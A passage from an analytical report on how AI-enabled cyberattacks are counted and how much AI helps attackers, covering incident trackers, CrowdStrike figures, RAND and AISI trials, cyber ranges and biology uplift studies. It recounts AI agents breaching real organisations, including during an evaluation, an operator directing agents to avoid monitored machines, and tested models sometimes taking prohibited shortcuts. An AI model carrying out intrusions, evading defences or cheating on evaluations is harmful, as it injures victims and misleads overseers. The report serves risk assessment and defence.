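Agents under test have also reached real organisations, as in the AISI incident described earlier. The ledger is described as covering attacks in which "attackers used AI". A strict reading excludes tests, because nobody ordered an attack on a real target. But its definition of an entry refers only to an "operation" and has no explicit rule for tests, so the total could include some.

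The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes an intrusion that happened during a test. In Incident 1627, an evaluation that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose internet domain matched that of a fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. The AI Incident Database holds 16 reports of that test, so anyone counting reports instead of incidents would count it 16 times. It also lists as an incident the launch of Xanthorox, an AI hacking product offered on darknet forums, although a product launch is not an attack.

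Other trackers add to the confusion. The OECD's incident monitor lists CrowdStrike's annual statistics as an entry, titled *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026). An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity of harm, so its agreement with the database is not independent confirmation.

### What Anthropic's catalogue of techniques leaves out

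Anthropic has used ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, to count what attackers asked its models to do. The catalogue divides an intrusion into 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting in, avoiding detection or taking data. It lists techniques under each tactic and gives each technique an identification number, so investigators at different firms can compare cases without depending on each other's wording.

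*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It records 13,873 observations (not attacks), covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. An observation seems to be one technique recorded once for one account, because observations average 16.7 per account and the median account used 16 techniques.

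Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% developed tools such as malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. That movement makes up 0.7% of the observations, so a reader who mistook observations for attackers would think it about nine times rarer than it was.

Every observation fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no identification numbers for an agent linking the stages of an attack by itself, changing course during an intrusion, or carrying out commands with no person involved, which is the behaviour Anthropic considers most dangerous. The agent-run espionage campaign GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk. A table of techniques would therefore make the campaign look much like the work of a person who had asked a chatbot for help with each technique.

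Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They had also selected the 832 accounts for having enough detail to classify, and an agent that runs commands probably leaves more detail than a short chat. Part of the score is Claude's grading of the attacker's skill, though the ranking barely changed when they removed that part. Anthropic presents the figures as evidence that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they are shares of a selected group, which can rise even if the number of attackers falls.

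### CrowdStrike's nearly threefold rise

CrowdStrike has published the closest thing to a monthly trend. It observed roughly 45 "agentic adversary attacks" in September 2026 and 126, about 2.8 times as many, in October with the month almost over. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports these figures from the news site CyberScoop.

CrowdStrike calls a campaign agentic if AI agents "make decisions and execute commands" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). A campaign that only uses AI to write the attackers' tools does not qualify. A victim's computer seldom shows whether a person or an AI made a decision, so analysts look for other evidence. In the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the operator instructing the agents in Chinese. It also published a list of traces left by ARTEX, the AI penetration-testing platform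 used in the campaign, so that other defenders can search for them (National Law Review, *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*). Speed is weaker evidence, because ordinary scripts are also fast. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

Analysts find a tool more often once they have learned to recognise it. ARTEX came out in July and CrowdStrike described the Vapor Panda campaign in October, so some of the rise between September and October may come from better recognition.

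It is also unclear what counts as one attack. CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda had compromised about 140 organisations, more than the entire October total of 126, so that total can't include every organisation that agents breached. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) put the figure of 140 in its headline, but this includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine. The reports mentioned earlier conflict because the agents' success rate was either about 70% or under 5%, depending on the standard of proof.

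CrowdStrike's other figures for 2026 also measure different things. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) announced in a headline that AI-enabled attacks had risen 89%, but the text attributed the rise to "AI-enabled adversaries". Under the second wording, the figure could include all the operations of a group that used AI in only one. In September, Meyers told SiliconANGLE that the firm had tracked about 26 agentic adversaries in 30 days, more than in the whole previous year. That figure counts groups, each of which could have carried out anywhere from one attack to hundreds.

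CrowdStrike's August report on threat hunting, the search for intruders that automatic defences have missed, includes a figure that the firm describes in two different ways. The press release says that detection leads triggered by AI agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by people, but the executive summary gives the rate of agent-triggered leads as 2.5 times that of human-triggered leads. If human-triggered leads grew by 10%, the press release means that agent-triggered leads grew by 25%, perhaps from a very small base. The summary could mean that agents triggered five leads for every two triggered by people.

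Neither reading gives a number of attacks, because a lead is something for an analyst to check, and a company's own programming agent could trigger one. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that CrowdStrike identifies more than 14 million leads a day and each year sends customers about 36,000 notifications of likely malicious incidents. That is roughly 140,000 leads for each notification.

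The most recent and broadest claim comes from CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, who said on television on 2 December that almost half of the attacks the firm had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, notes that nobody has independently verified his figures. Kurtz was speaking about CrowdStrike's results, and greater cyber threats help the company sell its products. His figure is the share of all tracked attacks in which AI played any part, so it is not comparable to the ledger's 45%, which is the share of AI-related reports in which AI did attack work.

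### Where the errors come from

An AI developer sees activity only on its own platform. If Anthropic bans an attacker who then switches to another company's model, the attacks may continue without appearing in Anthropic's records. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike could not identify one of the two models that Vapor Panda used. In the ledger, 170 of the 289 entries (59%) don't name a model.

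When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has a log. Investigators then depend largely on attackers' mistakes. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike could describe four campaigns in detail because the operators had left their agent software in open directories. One operator had only a limited grasp of security basics, yet used Claude Code with ready-made public instructions to break into government and private systems. This is stronger evidence of an unskilled intruder than any case in the previous section. But beginners are probably more likely than professionals to leave a server open, so the case can't show how common such intruders are.

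Security firms see mainly their customers' machines. CrowdStrike states that its threat-hunting report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, relies entirely on the firm's own intelligence. Attackers can also avoid this monitoring on purpose, as when Vapor Panda's operator told AI agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's software. Unrecorded intrusions may therefore be more likely than recorded ones to involve organisations that can't afford such protection.

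Victims often don't disclose intrusions, or disclose too little to be useful. The AI Incident Database lists a breach notified to Spain's data protection authority, in which an outsider reportedly used an AI agent to alter personal data and gain access to invoices. The authority has not identified the organisation, the attacker, the AI system, the date or the number of people affected. The same intrusion could also appear in a security firm's statistics, and no one would be able to tell that it was a duplicate.

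Even a thorough examination of a victim's computer may miss the use of AI. In a campaign against educational institutions that Kaspersky investigated, the language model ran on the attackers' server. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out commands, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Investigators with access only to that machine would have had to guess from the pattern of commands whether AI was involved. Such guesses can be wrong in either direction, because attackers can remove the tidy comments typical of AI-written code, and a person may reuse code with such comments that someone else generated. As more programmers use AI for all their work, the label "AI-assisted" will also come to apply to nearly all malicious software, so it will distinguish very little.

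Most of these errors make the count too low. If they stayed constant, the trend could still be right, but publicity changes how hard people look. After Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, investigators knew to look for agents, and editors knew that readers were interested. The AI Incident Database lists many articles about that one campaign.

### How reports can double while attacks stay level

Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks every year. Agents do most of the work in 200, and people do most of it in the other 800. In the first year, 5% of each kind become public. In the second year, investigators have learned to recognise agents and the press wants stories about them, so 25% of the agent-run attacks become public, compared with 6.25% of the others.

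| Kind of attack | Actual attacks, each year | Reports, year 1 | Reports, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly run by agents | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Mostly run by people | 800 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

Reports have doubled and the share involving agents has risen from 20% to 50%, even though the attackers did the same thing in both years.

In the real ledger, entries in which AI did attack work rose from 13 to 79 between 2025 and 2026, while the others rose from 67 to 98. If publicity alone caused this, attacks run by agents would have to have become about six times as likely to be made public, and other attacks about one and a half times as likely. That is possible, because investigators had hardly begun to look for agents in early 2025. But people released new attack tools during 2026, and several firms saw attackers using them, so a real increase, exaggerated by better detection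 and publicity, is more likely. The ledger can't be used to work out how much of the rise was real and how much was exaggeration.

### Why a count does not measure uplift

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted intrusions would not show how much AI helped attackers, because that depends on what they would have achieved without it.

An incident count doesn't show how often attackers succeed with AI, because most failed attempts are never made public. A hundred successful intrusions could come from 200 attempts with a 50% success rate or from 10,000 attempts with a 1% rate. The ledger makes the rate harder to estimate because it mixes failures with successes. Several of its entries for 2024 are failed attempts to impersonate company executives.

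The missing baseline matters even more, because a count of AI-assisted intrusions doesn't show how many would have happened without AI. Suppose a gang breaks into 50 companies a year by hand, then starts using agents and again breaks into 50. The number of AI-assisted intrusions rises from zero to 50, whether or not AI increased the harm. If the gang would still have broken into 50 by hand, AI may have saved it time but added no victims. If improved defences would have limited the gang to 30, AI added 20.

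Claims about changes in attackers' total output come closer to what is needed. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) says hackers more than doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek. It is an AI-generated summary that attributes the claim to unnamed researchers, so it is at best a reason to look for the original data. Even with that data, someone would have to rule out other causes of the increase, such as more staff or newly discovered flaws.

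By contrast, CrowdStrike's count of all intrusions, with or without AI, rose by only about 4% in the threat-hunting report, compared with 27% a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. The newer count includes automated attacks that earlier editions excluded, so the like-for-like change may have been smaller. CrowdStrike attributes the slower growth to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. Attackers may also have been using AI for intrusions they would have carried out anyway. But the report's data end in June 2026, before ARTEX appeared and before the rise CrowdStrike recorded in the autumn.

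## What do controlled tests show about AI and network intrusion?

For a limited task, a controlled trial can show what attackers would have achieved without AI, which incident records cannot. RAND ran one for AISI with 2025 chatbots and found little clear benefit. In 2026, agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, and later agents took over a simulated company network that had serious protections. But none of these tests had a novice use an agent to attack a network that someone was defending.

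### RAND's trial of chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave half of them AI tools and assigned the rest to control groups without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI wanted to know which kinds of attacker gain from AI, so the participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity.

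The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They were grouped into three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an intrusion from start to finish. Most differences in completion rates between groups were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more from AI, and note that other studies have also found that AI narrows differences in skill.

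The 18-point rise was not statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect of that size. RAND's summary omits the margins of error and the number of people in each skill tier, but the trial's total size allows a rough calculation. If half the participants were novices, there would have been about 39 with AI and 39 without. If AI raised their completion rate from 40% to 58%, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, would run from about −4 to +40 points. That range includes both no effect and a doubling of the completion rate. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 58% would have required nearly 120 novices in each group. For a rise from 10% to 28%, it would have required about 70 in each, which is still nearly as many people as were in the whole trial.

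The comparison between tiers is even weaker, because the 13-point gap (18 versus 5) would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way with the same group sizes. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if many of them could complete the easiest chain without help.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. The chatbots seem to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going, but not to have helped as much at every later stage. Since an intruder has to get through all the stages, help at the start could lead to many more attempts without many more successes. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

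Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but the finishers in each group may still differ. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the time saved.

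Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with the models' safeguards on. This is the right test for predicting what an ordinary customer could do, but it probably understates the help available from a model without safeguards.

Results from a hacking competition differ on who benefits from AI. SecurityBrief UK reports figures from Hack The Box, a security-training company, on 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Over three days and 36 challenges, the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many. Teams were not assigned agents at random, so those with agents may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. Both findings could still be true, because a novice may gain most from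 a chatbot's explanations, while an expert can notice when an agent is going wrong and redirect it.

### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the AI usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung. Participants in the trial had a chatbot from 2025 and eight hours for the harder challenges, and almost all of them failed.

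RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the re-test on 25 June. The re-test describes AI as of April, so the trial's main finding was already a poor guide to current agents when the trial was published. Developers and governments increasingly use such human trials to inform deployment and safety decisions (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and a decision-maker who relied on this one alone in June would have been badly misled.

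At least three things changed between RAND's two studies. The second used newer models, an agent that could run commands itself instead of a chatbot whose advice participants had to carry out, and RAND's own researchers instead of recruited novices. Because all three changed together, nobody can tell from these results how much each contributed.

At least two explanations fit the results. Perhaps the 2025 models could already produce the right steps, but participants lost track of them while copying commands and error messages back and forth. If so, the same models might have solved the challenges in 2025 inside Claude Code. Or perhaps the older models gave bad advice at the hard steps, and an agent using them would also have failed, only sooner. RAND could have tested which explanation was right inexpensively by running the older models inside Claude Code. A trial that gave novices the newer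 agent would have cost more, but it would have tested the claim in the re-test's title.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference, since the prompts contained no expertise, although a novice might not recognise a hung process or know how to respond. RAND also thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is a bigger inference, because a real intruder must also choose a target, reach it and avoid getting caught.

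In one run of the re-test, a model used the progress that a different model had already made against the target. This saved time and money, so the time and cost of that run understate what the challenge would take from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues see such reuse of earlier progress as a danger for organisations that have only partly cleaned up after an intrusion.

### How a cyber range works

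A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill at a time. AISI started with public challenges of this kind, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). It turned to cyber ranges because it found the challenges too simple and unrealistic, with little to represent the monitoring that defenders do.

To build a range, testers connect virtual computers into a simulated company network, run ordinary services on them and usually plant weaknesses so that at least one route leads to the goal. They give the agent a goal and a computer with access to the network. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Testers record how far along the route each run got,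 so failed runs also provide information about what the agent can do.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The intruder starts with access to the network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from the first survey to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

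A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in the earlier test that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes.

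Ten attempts are too few for close comparisons. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 the range is about 26% to 88%. Two models with the same true success rate of about 45% would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on Cooling Tower also points to improvement but rests on only three successful runs. Even scores on AISI's larger set of narrow tasks vary. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, while Digital Watch gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than Digital Watch's scores for the two models, though the task sets may have differed.

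How far an agent gets also depends on how much the tester spends on computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by AISI, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps on average, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI's budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 a run with Opus 4.6. An attacker who spent $850 on ten times as many tokens might therefore get further with the same model than AISI did.

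### How fast are agents improving?

AISI has measured or estimated how long a human expert would need for each of its narrow tasks. It uses a model's success rates to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, measured in human expert time rather than the agent's running time.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2^(12/*d*). In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, a factor of about 5.9 a year. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

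Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were no longer hard enough to tell. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. The estimates for long tasks are also the least certain, because AISI has timed experts on only a few of them.

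The February estimate has some independent support. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. But *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was any sudden jump. It argues that the newest models are in line with long-term trends, and points out that researchers in early 2025 forecast scores on a programming benchmark fairly accurately a year ahead. That forecast was about programming, so it doesn't rebut AISI's finding that new models did better at intrusion than predicted by the fast trend that had fitted earlier ones.

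### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

By December 2026 AISI had built several harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, including a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. Its designers did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

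Mathur gives the counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra's total excludes one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

| Range | Model | AISI's report | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
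| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Small samples matter less here because chance can't plausibly explain the difference between a model that succeeded in all twelve attempts and one that never succeeded in comparable tests. The first model's true success rate could still be as low as about 74%.

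The agents also behaved differently from what AISI had seen on earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had spent five months on the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

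The fastest run took the five hours given in that headline and cost about $50. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also gives five hours, as though that were typical. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost far less than a skilled person's wages for the same time.

A configuration error made the range easier than its designers intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The result is therefore good evidence that the agents can spread through a network after getting in, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error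 and to test future agents from starting points both outside and inside the network.

Another evaluator, the security firm Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems with OpenAI's cooperation. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but most of the challenges remained unsolved, so a perfect score on one range doesn't mean that a model can break into any system.

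### How long until anyone can download such a model?

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so a paying customer should not expect the same results. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones therefore roughly indicates how long developers' access controls can keep a given ability from attackers.

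In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI compared each open model with the closed models that had similar scores, then measured the time between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

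DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so the 4-to-7-month figure applies to the best open model, not open models in general. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked a security skill or lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

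The open models cost much less at their developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. An attacker with many possible targets may prefer 70 attempts with a weaker model to one with a stronger model, which may help explain why cheap DeepSeek models turned up so often in the attacks that used ARTEX.

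Help Net Security reports that the NCSC now puts open models four to six months behind closed ones and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. The forecast assumes this lag will hold. AISI cautioned in July that its results were not a prediction of whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag measured while closed models improved steadily may lengthen after a sudden improvement, or shorten if developers of open models quickly learn to reproduce it.

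### From a test network to a real one

An attacker who uses an agent must obtain a capable model that will cooperate, get into the network, reach something valuable inside it, and finish before anyone stops the attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances at these four stages, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones went well:

P(success) = P(usable model) × P(entry) × P(reaches goal) × P(finishes in time)

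AISI's ranges measure the third term. Its testers guarantee the first by removing safeguards, largely guarantee the second by giving the agent access to the network, and guarantee the fourth by having nobody respond. If the third term were 100% and the other three were 50% each, the attack would succeed about one time in eight. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary by target. But one in eight would be an excellent rate for a criminal with a thousand possible targets, and it is close to the one in twelve sites that the Cairn operator's agents breached.

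The fourth term is the largest unknown. The Last Ones had neither active defenders nor defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team or AI system to investigate alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a team watching its network around the clock time to notice and respond, but an attack that began on Friday night would have finished before a company that checks its alerts on Monday morning saw them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

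The weaknesses in a range can also make it a poor model of a real network. If testers plant a route, an agent's success shows that it can find a route when there is one, but not how many real networks have one. Zero Energy had no planted route, but its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and an up-to-date network might have had fewer weaknesses for the agents to exploit. It was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Some of these differences made the agents' task easier, but forgotten systems and careless users usually help an intruder, so a typical company could be an easier target than Zero Energy.

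The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results are neither proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without help. He based this judgement on the NCSC's knowledge of common security practice. AISI's test did not estimate that share.

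Test conditions can also make agents seem less capable than they are. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. AISI also ran Zero Energy without internet access. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls AISI introduced before resuming most of its work. Those controls protect outsiders, but AISI had originally provided internet access to match what an attacker would have, so offline tests may underestimate what an agent could do for a criminal.

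Some successes may be less impressive than they look. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI's cyber tests sometimes took shortcuts the rules prohibited.

AISI's results are evidence of what the models can do, but AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, known as uplift. RAND's trial had the comparison needed to measure uplift, but it used chatbots that are less capable than today's agents.

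Both RAND and AISI point out that defenders can use the same models. Suppose agents could get through 60% of companies' networks, but the companies first used agents to find and close the routes in two-thirds of the vulnerable networks. The attackers' success rate would fall to 20%, even though their agents were just as capable. A test that measures only the attacking side would give 60% in both cases.

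The evidence on defence is thinner than the evidence on attack. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar case study in the UK government. Neither exercise had a control group, so they can't show how many problems staff would have found without AI. Detecting an attack in progress may be harder for AI. SecurityBrief US reports that the security company Simbian tested models on real monitoring data and found them far from able to work as defenders on their own. If that still holds, agents may currently be more useful for finding weaknesses in advance than for catching an intruder, and the benefit will go mostly to organisations with enough staff to fix what the agents find.

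## Do language models help novices with dangerous biology?

Two controlled trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 help novices with biology. In one, novices who used the models answered difficult biology questions more than three times as accurately as novices who had only the internet. In the other, which tested laboratory work, novices with models of the same generation were no more likely than others to complete the main tasks. These results are compatible because a correct written answer is only part of what laboratory work requires, and because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. No published trial appears to have tested how much models released in 2026, or AI agents, help people with biology.

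### Early studies of written plans

Researchers began by comparing written plans. In a 2023 experiment, RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written with only the internet. A study that OpenAI published in January 2024 also tested written work, not laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

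Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

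Anthropic also ran a small laboratory experiment in 2024, in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and a trial can't detect help with tasks that people complete anyway. With so few participants the evidence is weak, but the result suggested that tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, might be less of an obstacle than many specialists had assumed.

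### The Active Site laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner complete real laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

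The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Between late June and late August 2025, participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The models ran without safety classifiers, so an ordinary customer might have got less help.

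Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. These tasks resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked.

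The trial was carefully run. The researchers registered the main outcome before it began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four of its 76 members admitted using them occasionally, but leaving those four out changed none of the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but Hong and colleagues say it had no authority over the design. Developers have an interest in a reassuring result, so the advance registration is valuable.

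The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rates below for the other four tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
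|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

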